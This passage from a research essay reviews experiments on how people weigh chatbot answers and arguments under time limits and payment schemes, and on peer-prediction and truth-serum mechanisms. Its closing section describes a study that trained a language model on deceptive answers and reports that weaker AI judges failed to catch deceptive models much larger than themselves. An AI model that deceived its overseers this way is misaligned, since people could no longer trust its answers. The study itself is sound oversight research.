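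More time clearly helped people who worked without the chatbot. On one puzzle, 46.9% were right with unlimited time and 32.6% with a 30-second limit. Time helped people who consulted the chatbot much less. Even with unlimited time, they followed 80% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, a d' of about 0.2. With 30 seconds, they followed 67% and 72%. The difference between the two conditions could easily be due to chance.

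People who used the chatbot at least twice were right on only 20% of the puzzles where it was wrong, even without a time limit. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In another of their experiments, access to the chatbot made people more confident even though about half of its answers were wrong. This added confidence casts doubt on the idea that readers will use extra time to check, because people who already feel sure have little reason to look again. The experiment in which people could spend 20 minutes researching each question online raises a similar doubt.

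However, Shaw and Nave only allowed people more time. They didn't make anyone wait, or answer before opening the chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a chatbot as well as how much time they had. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer to deal with contaminated water if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. Some participants could use it only at the beginning, some throughout, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all. The researchers awarded points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy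 the sources were, and subtracted points for errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the beginning | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Only at the end | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting alone helped only when people had enough time to finish their own thinking. With 10 minutes, the people who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays, and many couldn't make good use of it once they had it. With 30 minutes, they scored as well as people who worked entirely alone and higher than people who had the chatbot from the start. The difference from the latter group wasn't statistically significant in direct comparisons, but the overall reversal in ranking with more time was.

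With the extra 20 minutes, people who began with the chatbot produced hardly any more arguments that it hadn't already given them, while people who began alone produced about two more each. This suggests that a pause helps more before reading an AI's argument than after, when the argument has already shaped what the reader thinks about.

Still, nobody in this experiment had to catch a flawed argument. In testing, the researchers found no case where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the essays show how well people think with a reliable assistant. The closest test of scrutiny was a question about how trustworthy each document was. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout got 34% of these ratings right, compared with 44% of those without it.

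### Time to weigh an argument

Questions about headlines, meals and puzzles have right answers that people can check. A few experiments have given people time to think about ethics and philosophy, which are closer to conceptual research, and this made very little difference.

The most relevant experiments asked whether time helps readers tell a strong argument from a weak one. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had people read about consensual sex between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. They reported that the strength of the argument made a difference when readers had time to reflect on it, as the view predicts. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect, but did not find the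 same result. Among the first 347 students, neither argument strength nor time made any difference. Among the next 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was the same with and without the two minutes.

These students said how acceptable the behaviour was, not how good the argument was. Some may have noticed that the weak argument was flawed without changing their answer, since few people change their view of incest because of one paragraph, strong or weak. But if two minutes of reflection reliably exposed bad arguments, some sign of it should have appeared among more than a thousand students.

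Delay also seems to have little effect on other moral judgements. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, about 1,500 people judged moral statements and scenarios, either under time pressure or after a forced delay. The delay more than doubled the average time people took, from 7 to 17 seconds on the shorter questions, but their judgements were nearly the same. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure has had inconsistent effects on moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. It made people more willing to kill the one in some experiments, less willing in others, and no different in the rest. Since there is no agreed right answer to these dilemmas, a change in either direction wouldn't show that people were judging better.

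Philosophers have a similar dispute about the imaginary cases they often use to test theories. For example, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago. Does she know what time it is? Most philosophers say no, but many other people say yes. Surveys suggest that answers to such cases depend on things that shouldn't matter, like the order in which people read them. Some philosophers reply that the surveys only record snap judgements, and that people would answer differently if they thought carefully.

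Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this view on four kinds of philosophical case, most of them about knowledge. They forced some participants to wait before answering and told them to read slowly and imagine variations of the story. Others had to give reasons, did a task meant to make them think analytically, or could earn money. The researchers summed up the results as "Nothing mattered." People inclined to think analytically didn't answer differently either.

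A defender of reflection can object that participants didn't reflect deeply enough. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks that careful judgement about such cases takes a dialogue, in which someone varies the examples and draws out their implications. Kneer and colleagues didn't test that kind of reflection, partly because philosophers don't usually reflect that way themselves. It's also unclear how far their result applies to AI arguments, because they asked participants to judge a story, not to find a flaw. But it does suggest that people mostly keep their first impression when they have nothing to check it against.

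If that's right, extra time helps most on questions of medium difficulty. UK AISI makes a related point about people who rate AI outputs, citing research that the best policy is to decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions. More thought adds little in either case and leaves less time for other outputs.

### Do people spend the time defending their first answer?

Mercier and Sperber would expect a forced delay to do harm. If people who reason alone mostly look for reasons to keep their opinion, a delay gives them more time to find some. In the experiments on selective laziness, people who wrote a justification for a quick answer kept their wrong answers about as often as their right ones.

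Zhi and colleagues' results also seem to support the objection, but only weakly. They measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of valid arguments an essay gave for the company's offer and the number against it. Among people without a chatbot, this difference rose from 2.49 with 10 minutes to 4.41 with 30, and the researchers suggest that long independent thinking can entrench a one-sided view. But the total number of arguments also rose, from 3.03 to 5.12, and an essay with more arguments has room for a larger difference. As a share of all arguments, the difference rose only from about 82% to 86%, so the extra time gave people more to say for the side they already favoured without making their essays much more one-sided.

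Consulting the chatbot late reduced the imbalance, to about 65% in the 30-minute group, with no loss of arguments. Eight people had argued only against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of about two arguments in its favour, all of which appeared in the chatbot's replies. One of them had asked only whether the city should accept, and GPT-4o had listed pros and cons. The second look helped because the chatbot supplied new arguments. A chatbot that argued for only one side might not have helped.

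The strongest evidence against the objection is still the study by Bago and colleagues, in which a second look did not change partisan bias. The two sets of results may be compatible. Readers who pause over a headline can check it independently against what they already know about the world, but with a policy or philosophical claim they mostly have their own opinions to consult.

### Questions from an AI before a discussion

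Li and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of reflection while avoiding this problem. They recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three policies in groups of three: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked questions to help them think but never argued for a side. Some answered similar questions in writing about their own view, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video.

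Writing alone didn't improve the discussions, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did. Mercier and Sperber predict this effect, but it was small (0.14 standard deviations) and came from one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Writing also made people rate their own understanding of the policy lower, as Fernbach's step-by-step explanations had.

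Talking to the chatbot improved the discussions by 0.31 standard deviations compared with watching the video and 0.27 compared with writing. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the chatbot had a better discussion than the typical group that had watched the video. Before the discussion began, 30% of people who had talked to the chatbot changed their position, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved equally far. Writing and talking to the chatbot both took seven minutes, so the benefit came from the chatbot's responses and continued questions rather than from the delay.

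"Better discussion" here means people justified their views, respected opposing arguments and looked for common ground. The policies had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became better at spotting flaws. The researchers used the same AI model, Google's Gemma 4, to question participants and grade the discussions. They checked its grades against another Google model and a sample of human ratings, but Gemma might still have graded the kind of talk it encouraged too favorably.

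The gain appeared only in groups that included people on both sides of the policy. Where everyone had started on the same side, the chatbot made no difference and the discussions were worse in all three conditions. The seven minutes of good questions seem to have prepared people to argue with someone who disagreed.

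## Paying readers to be accurate

Readers who have more time still need a reason to use it. Someone paid a fixed fee to judge arguments earns the same whether they check a claim or skim past it, and even a conscientious reader gets tired. One remedy is to pay readers for right answers or charge them for wrong ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people who follow an AI's wrong answer have often chosen to do so rather than fallen for a bias. Checking takes effort and following the AI takes none, so people check only when they expect it to be worth the effort. For example, few people let their email program write an important message to their boss, because a mistake could have serious consequences.

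### When checking pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this idea into a formula. Suppose a right answer earns the reader γ, a wrong one costs them β, and working out the answer takes effort that they value at λ. They are right with probability P_AI if they accept the AI's answer and P_H if they work it out themselves. Working it out pays if

(P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) > λ

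For example, suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time, that a reader who checks its answers is right 90% of the time, and that checking takes 2 cents' worth of effort. If a right answer earns 10 cents and there is no penalty for a wrong one, checking raises the reader's expected reward by only 1 cent. A sensible reader won't check, even though checking would make them more accurate. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking raises the expected reward by 5 cents, so a sensible reader will check.

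| Right without checking | Right after checking | Smallest reward that justifies 2 cents of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 20 cents |
| 80% | 82% | $1.00 |
| 98% | 100% | $1.00 |
| 80% | 80% | None is large enough |

The required reward rises quickly when checking doesn't help much, either because the AI is so reliable that even a perfect checker would catch few mistakes or because the reader rarely finds the flaw. If readers can't see the flaw at all, paying them won't make them more accurate.

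Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents.

Making the AI's answer easier to check reduced over-reliance about two and a half times as much as the higher payment did, by the researchers' estimates. For half of the participants, they drew the AI's proposed route on the maze, so that a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. In an earlier experiment, they wrote the route out as directions ("left, up, right"), which was no better than giving no explanation. They compare these directions to a written argument, which a reader also has to follow step by step. If that's right, AI-written arguments take a lot of effort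 to check, and readers will need larger rewards to check them.

### A month's income for the right answer

Most experiments pay small amounts, so people might reason well if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of a different kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

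Some students got puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and others got Wason's four-card task. A third kind of question asked for a probability. For example, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer? The answer is about 8%, but most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is.

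| Question | Extra time spent when the bonus was $130 | Right answers, $1.30 bonus | Right answers, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball puzzles | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, as counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Four cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Four cards, as drinking ages in a bar | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students worked harder for the larger bonus on every kind of question, but only the improvement on the bat-and-ball puzzles was statistically significant. In another task, students compared a quantity with an arbitrary number before estimating it. The larger bonus made them spend 24% longer, but the arbitrary number influenced their estimates just as much. The researchers had asked 68 people, mostly professional experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected the larger bonus to improve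 performance by about 25%.

Enke and colleagues suggest that the bat-and-ball puzzles are different because people can disprove the tempting answer with a simple sum. The other problems need "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort alone doesn't supply. On the abstract card problem, for example, a bonus worth a month's income didn't improve students' answers, but most of Moshman and Geil's discussion groups solved a version of it. Another person can point out a missed card, whereas a bonus only encourages the reader to keep looking. These were puzzles, though, so they don't show how often readers of AI arguments lack skill rather than effort.

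### Paying people to say what they believe

Payment can also change people's answers without making them think harder or better. A Republican might suspect that an embarrassing story about Donald Trump is true but call it false out of loyalty. A small reward for accuracy could get them to say it is true.

Researchers ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans to test whether paying people for accuracy helps them judge political news. In the first, 462 people judged the accuracy of 16 headlines, half of them true, and half of the participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. These participants got 11.0 headlines right on average, compared with 10.4 for the others, and their bias towards headlines that suited their own party was 31% smaller.

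Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants believed 38% of these, and paid participants believed 52%. Payment made no clear difference to how many false headlines people believed.

Perhaps the paid participants were only guessing what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the researchers gave some people in the last experiment a short message instead of money. It said that most people value accuracy, that sharing false stories hurts one's reputation, and that they would learn their score. Belief in true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44% with the message and to 49% with money. The message gave people no financial reason to hide their real opinions, so at least some of them seem to have changed their answers to match what they thought was true. They may also have thought harder, but they are unlikely to have become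 more skilled, because nobody taught them anything.

If payment mostly brings out what people already know, it should help less with unfamiliar claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports a test of this with 350 online workers. The researchers chose 20 little-known, politically charged findings from academic journals and rewrote half of them to state the opposite. Half of the workers earned 10 cents for each finding they classified correctly. Payment did little to overcome partisan belief. The pooled analysis of 30 misinformation experiments found payment more helpful, so the evidence is mixed. But an AI's argument on an open conceptual question is probably more like an unfamiliar research finding than a headline about a famous politician.

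### Payment when an AI supplies the answer

The most encouraging experiment with AI advice is another by Shaw and Nave, who gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 92% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, compared with 88% and 80% for the other participants. Their d', a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, so they weren't just more suspicious of the chatbot.

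The researchers gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell how much each helped. The feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Together, they raised the share of right answers from 42% to 64% on a puzzle that participants had to solve without the chatbot. In Nairobi, offering a month's income instead of no bonus raised the share by only about 14 percentage points on similar puzzles. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it seems unlikely that 20 cents caused most of the improvement. Readers of philosophical arguments can't get such feedback.

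*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested payment without feedback. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, asked online workers to fact-check sentences that Google's Gemini models had written and an AI fact-checker had been unsure about. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. This bonus made them slower but not clearly more accurate. Without AI help, workers offered the bonus got 68.9% right and the others got 67.3%. When an AI found evidence for them, workers offered the bonus got 72.4% right and the others got 73.3%.

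When the AI also gave its reasoning and a verdict, paid workers still did much worse on sentences it had misjudged than paid workers without an AI. The form of the bonus might partly explain this. The average worker scored well below 80%, so some may have decided they had no chance of earning it. But without AI help, payment improved accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

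Charging for mistakes should make people more willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI used in the study nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so it made sense to answer only when more than 50% sure.

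In one of these experiments, with 843 people, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question. With money at stake, participants who could consult the AI did so for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 otherwise. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without the AI who faced the same stakes answered 27% of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to 41%. These averages imply that people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent, so both groups would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

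The stakes made people rely less on the adviser, but its advice was almost always wrong, so any increase in distrust would have improved their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether payment helps people tell good advice from bad. These results are also hard to compare with the others because each team paid people differently. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of payment in studies of human decisions with AI, calls for a more standard approach.

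No study seems to have varied payment while people judged a mix of sound and flawed AI-written arguments. Shaw and Nave come closest to measuring how well people tell good answers from bad ones, but they used puzzles. Jain and colleagues used AI-written text, but people could look up the facts in it.

### Paying for the wrong thing

Paying readers for accuracy usually requires knowing which answers are right, and on a conceptual question nobody may know. Some payment rules are meant to work without that knowledge, but people may be tempted to reward something easier to observe, which can be worse than not paying.

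Holstein and colleagues paid people to think independently. Their 180 participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI suggesting a label for each. One group earned 6 pence per right label. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's label. This bonus cut the share of suggestions that people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. With the bonus, people chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's label anyway 45% of the time, against 17% without it, and some participants admitted that they did this for the money.

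A third group could earn a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.3%, and rose from 50% to 57% on images that people usually label better than the AI does. This works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it's right, which is easy to check for photographs but not for arguments about ethics.

Paying readers to agree with an AI would be worse. Suppose a company uses an AI to grade its human reviewers and pays them when their verdicts match. A reviewer who copies the AI's verdict always gets paid, and one who reports a flaw that the AI missed loses money. Even a skilled reviewer then has no financial reason to check. The news experiments included a milder version of this problem. Researchers paid some people both for being accurate and for picking out stories that their political allies would like. These people were less accurate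 than those paid only for accuracy, and not clearly more accurate than those who weren't paid.

Paying for each verdict discourages checking too, because a slow reader earns less. If a reader earns 50 cents per verdict and takes two minutes to skim an argument or ten to check it, checking means giving up four other verdicts, worth $2. If checking makes the reader 10 percentage points more likely to be right, a bonus for a correct verdict would have to exceed $20 to make checking worthwhile.

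A bonus for each correct verdict can reward carelessness. If 95% of an AI's arguments are sound, a reader who accepts them all without reading earns 95% of the maximum bonus. Paying readers only for rejecting flawed arguments lets them collect every bonus by rejecting everything. To prevent this, the payer would also have to charge them for each sound argument they reject, and doing that fairly requires knowing which arguments are sound.

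## Paying for honest judgements when nobody knows the right answer

Suppose a research funder asks ten philosophers to judge an AI-written argument that no computer could ever be conscious. The funder would like to pay the ones who are right, but nobody knows who they are. It could instead pay philosophers whose verdicts match, but that rewards them for guessing what most people will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an online game in which two players scored points for giving the same picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx scores more by writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a philosopher who finds a subtle flaw that most colleagues would miss earns more by calling the argument sound.

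### Predicting another reader's verdict

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way to pay for honest product ratings and academic reviews when nobody knows the right answer. The method, called peer prediction, would pay a judge according to how well her verdict predicts another judge's, whether or not the two match.

The payment uses a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters the most, on average, when they state the probability they really believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and says so scores 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 on average, or about −0.61. She averages −0.76 if she says 90% and −0.69 if she says 50%. The scores are negative, but the payer can add the same amount to all of them, or multiply them all by the same positive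 number to make careful work worthwhile, without changing which forecast pays best.

Miller and colleagues give a worked example about products that also works for arguments. Half of the arguments are sound. A sound argument seems sound to 85% of its readers, and a flawed one seems sound to 45%. The readers and the payer all know these figures, a shared starting point that economists call a common prior. Each reader forms an impression that nobody else can see, known as a private signal, and reports "sound" or "flawed". The payer uses that report to calculate how likely another reader is to say "sound", and applies the scoring rule once the other reader has reported.

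A reader who sees a flaw should think the argument is 79% likely to be flawed. But many people miss flaws, so there is still a 54% chance that the other reader will say "sound". If the funder paid for matching verdicts, she would earn more by saying "sound" too. A reader who sees no flaw should expect the other to say "sound" 71% of the time. The scoring rule turns these figures into payments:

| Report | Score if the other says "sound" | Score if the other says "flawed" | Average for a reader who saw a flaw | Average for a reader who saw none |
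|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| "Flawed" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.67 |

Both readers do best by reporting honestly if each expects the other to do the same. The reader who saw a flaw loses by saying "sound" because the payer then scores her as if she were 71% sure of the other reader's verdict, when she is only 54% sure. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

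### Other equilibria

The same payments have other equilibria. If everyone says "sound" about every argument, each reader scores −0.34, while honest readers average about −0.63. Nobody gains by switching to "flawed", because saying "flawed" when the other reader says "sound" scores −0.62. Readers could therefore earn more without reading anything, and the payer would learn nothing about the arguments.

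Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has reported to choose whose verdict each reader's is compared with, and making readers fund each other's payments so that the group as a whole can't profit from colluding. But readers who all said "sound" would still avoid the work of reading.

The payer also has to know how often readers approve of sound arguments and how often they approve of flawed ones. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these rates from past ratings, by sorting products into types according to the share of people who rated them highly. This makes sense for films, but if nobody can check the arguments, the "sound" type would just be the arguments that most readers call sound. Peer prediction can at best get readers to report their impressions honestly, and those impressions may still be wrong.

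Another difficulty is that readers' suspicions vary in strength, so they have to decide how much suspicion justifies saying "flawed". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, point out that the guarantees behind peer prediction usually assume signals of a few distinct kinds, such as "flaw" and "no flaw". They instead model judges who answer yes or no depending on whether a graded impression passes a threshold. If readers work this way, a payment meant to make them honest might also change how suspicious they have to be before they object, which would be a criterion shift.

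### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT published a scheme in 2004 that doesn't require the payer to know the common prior. His Bayesian truth serum asks each reader whether the argument is flawed and what share of readers will call it flawed. The score has two parts:

score = ln(x / y) + α × Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

In the first part, x is the share of readers who gave the same answer as this reader, and y is the average share that readers predicted for that answer (Prelec uses a geometric average). The second part rewards accurate prediction by comparing the reader's predicted share for each possible answer k, pₖ, with the actual share, xₖ. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The payer chooses α, which sets how much prediction counts.

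Suppose 35% of readers call an argument flawed, and on average they predicted that 20% would. Readers who said "flawed" get ln(0.35/0.20), or about 0.56, for their answer. Readers who said "sound" get ln(0.65/0.80), or about −0.21. If α, the weight on prediction accuracy, is 1, a reader who predicted 20% also loses 0.06 for inaccuracy, and one who predicted 5% loses 0.43.

A reader can expect to gain by giving her honest opinion, even though she doesn't know which answer will turn out more common than predicted, because her own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose 35% of readers object to a flawed argument of this kind and 10% object to a sound one, and that readers start out thinking there is a 35% chance that this one is flawed. Those who then see a flaw should predict that 26% will object, and those who see none should predict 17%, which averages out at about 20%.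 A reader who sees a flaw can expect to score about 0.17 for saying "flawed" and −0.10 for saying "sound". One who sees no flaw can expect about −0.25 for "flawed" and 0.01 for "sound".

### When to believe the minority

In this example, everyone predicts that fewer than 35% of readers will object, because they allow for the chance that the argument is sound. If 35% do object, the argument is flawed, even though most readers accepted it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this into a rule for combining votes in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

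Prelec and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it's a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than predicted. When they asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the correct answer, "yes", was both the majority answer and more popular than predicted.

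Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't solve the problem, because people who said yes about Philadelphia were about as confident as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always work. They constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite right answers, and only people's predictions of the vote distinguished them.

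The rule works only if flawed arguments attract more objections than sound ones and readers know roughly how many to expect. Suppose 35% of readers reject a sound argument because a common misconception makes one of its premises sound absurd, but readers predicted that only 20% would. The rule would then reject the argument, even though the majority had rightly accepted it. The rule also can't detect a flaw that nobody notices, because there are no surprising votes to count. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

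In a test on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the vote would be close to even.

The artworks show how the surprisingly popular rule can improve on a majority vote. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of a panel of professionals was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and the majority vote counted this shared assumption many times. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A panel judging AI arguments might make a similar mistake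 if everyone assumed that such arguments are usually sound. But all of these questions had answers that could be looked up or prices that could be checked, and none involved judging an argument.

### Trying the payments on people

It is hard to test whether these payments make people honest, because the schemes are meant for cases where nobody can check the answers. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices. Psychologists whose rewards were based on the truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a comparison group did. They were probably more honest, but nobody could confirm their answers.

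*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested payments for honest reports in a game where the researchers knew the truth because they had set it up. In 2014, nearly 2,000 people played the game online. A computer chose one of two Halloween houses. In one, 20% of the sweets were M&M's, in the other 70% were, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received a sweet from the chosen house and reported its kind to a clown, who paid the players by comparing their reports. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier reports.

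Under the first payment rule, players averaged $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always said M&M's. By the last of 20 rounds, about 46% of the groups were all saying M&M's whatever they had received, and at most 5% had settled on honesty. The researchers then tried payments that made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same report. That stopped them doing so, but no group settled on honesty. When people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

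The experiment shows that a scheme with an honest equilibrium can make people less honest than no scheme at all. It doesn't show that a flat fee is best for people judging arguments. Honesty took no effort in this game, whereas finding a flaw takes a lot of work, and a flat fee gives readers no reason to do it. The instructions also told players that they could claim to have either sweet.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they improve honesty. He concludes that nobody can yet recommend them for science, policy or business. One problem is that most are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate. Miller and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, which is that honest judges will sometimes lose money through bad luck and may blame their honesty.

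### Polished prose as a shared cue

Theorists have found payment schemes that stop readers from earning more by always saying "sound". One scheme pays a reader 1 point for agreeing with another reader about an argument, minus the rate at which their verdicts on unrelated arguments would match. Two readers who always say "sound" earn nothing, because their verdicts on unrelated arguments would always match too.

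Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that such schemes still fail because the schemes assume that readers learn only one thing about each item. They were thinking of students who grade each other's essays. Every grader can see at a glance how long an essay is, how it's laid out and how many grammatical mistakes it has, though these may have little to do with its quality.

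Suppose half of the arguments are flawed and careful readers are right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two such readers agree about the same argument 68% of the time and about unrelated arguments 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18 points on average. If readers instead judge only the prose, calling the more polished half of the arguments sound and the rest flawed, they always agree about the same argument and agree half of the time about unrelated ones, so each earns 0.50 points.

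Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on readers' reports can guarantee that careful reading pays best when the payer doesn't know in advance what pattern of reports careful readers would produce. If readers can produce the same pattern by following a cue that takes little effort to check, they earn the same money for less work, and the payer can't tell the difference.

Nearly all AI-written arguments are polished, so readers might use another cue, such as length or whether the conclusion sounds familiar. They could do this without conspiring, if each suspected that the others were skimming. The payer could ask readers to rate style and soundness separately, similar to what Miller and colleagues propose for ratings with several dimensions. This works only if no other cue that readers notice helps them predict each other's verdicts.

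### Checking a sample

Gao and colleagues propose comparing some of the verdicts with those of a trusted judge, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few of the essays. Readers get a reward for agreeing with the trusted verdict and a flat payment for unchecked verdicts. Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues used such a system in a large university class over three years and reported that it worked well.

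Suppose reading an argument carefully takes $2 worth of effort. A careful reader agrees with the trusted verdict 80% of the time, and a reader who relies on a quick cue agrees 50% of the time. If the reward for agreement is $100, careful reading earns an extra $30 on average each time the payer checks. Careful reading is therefore worth the effort if the payer checks more than one argument in 15, whatever the other readers do.

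Gao and colleagues show that, under conditions that all the schemes they examined meet, using peer prediction on the unchecked arguments requires at least as many checks as not using it. Suppose the payer in the example also gives $10 for agreeing with another reader on each unchecked argument. If everyone else uses the easy cue, a careful reader agrees with them only half of the time, and so earns $5 less on average for each of these arguments than by using the cue. The payer now has to check more than one argument in five before it's worth being the only careful reader.

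Trusted judges are hard to find for conceptual research. Gao and colleagues allow trusted verdicts to be noisy but not biased. A teaching assistant can probably grade an essay without much bias. But a panel of experts could spend a week judging whether an argument about machine consciousness is flawed and still be fooled by the same thing as everyone else. The payments would then encourage readers to repeat the panel's mistake.

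A trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, gives some reason to think that trusted judges can help even so. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid some for accuracy, some for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records), and some a flat fee. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. People paid to match the superforecasters also took as long and consulted as many sources as people paid for accuracy.

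This is the most promising result for readers of AI arguments, since a funder could pay them to predict what a few careful experts will conclude. But the participants had good reason to think that the superforecasters would be right, so trying to match them was much like trying to be right. Philosophers don't have comparable track records. An expert who notices something the panel will probably miss would also earn more by keeping quiet about it, like the player who recognises the Iberian lynx.

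### Peer prediction for language models

AI developers face the same problem when they train a model on questions that they can't mark themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to decide which of a model's answers to reward. Several models answer a question in their own words. A much smaller model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model scores well if its answer made the first one easier to predict:

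score = ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer)

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. They used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including philosophy, and used the right answers only to measure the results.

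Asking the small model to grade the answers directly worked less well, as did asking a 7-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction could still identify deception when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. A weak model may be able to detect that one answer makes another less surprising even when it can't judge whether an answer is right.

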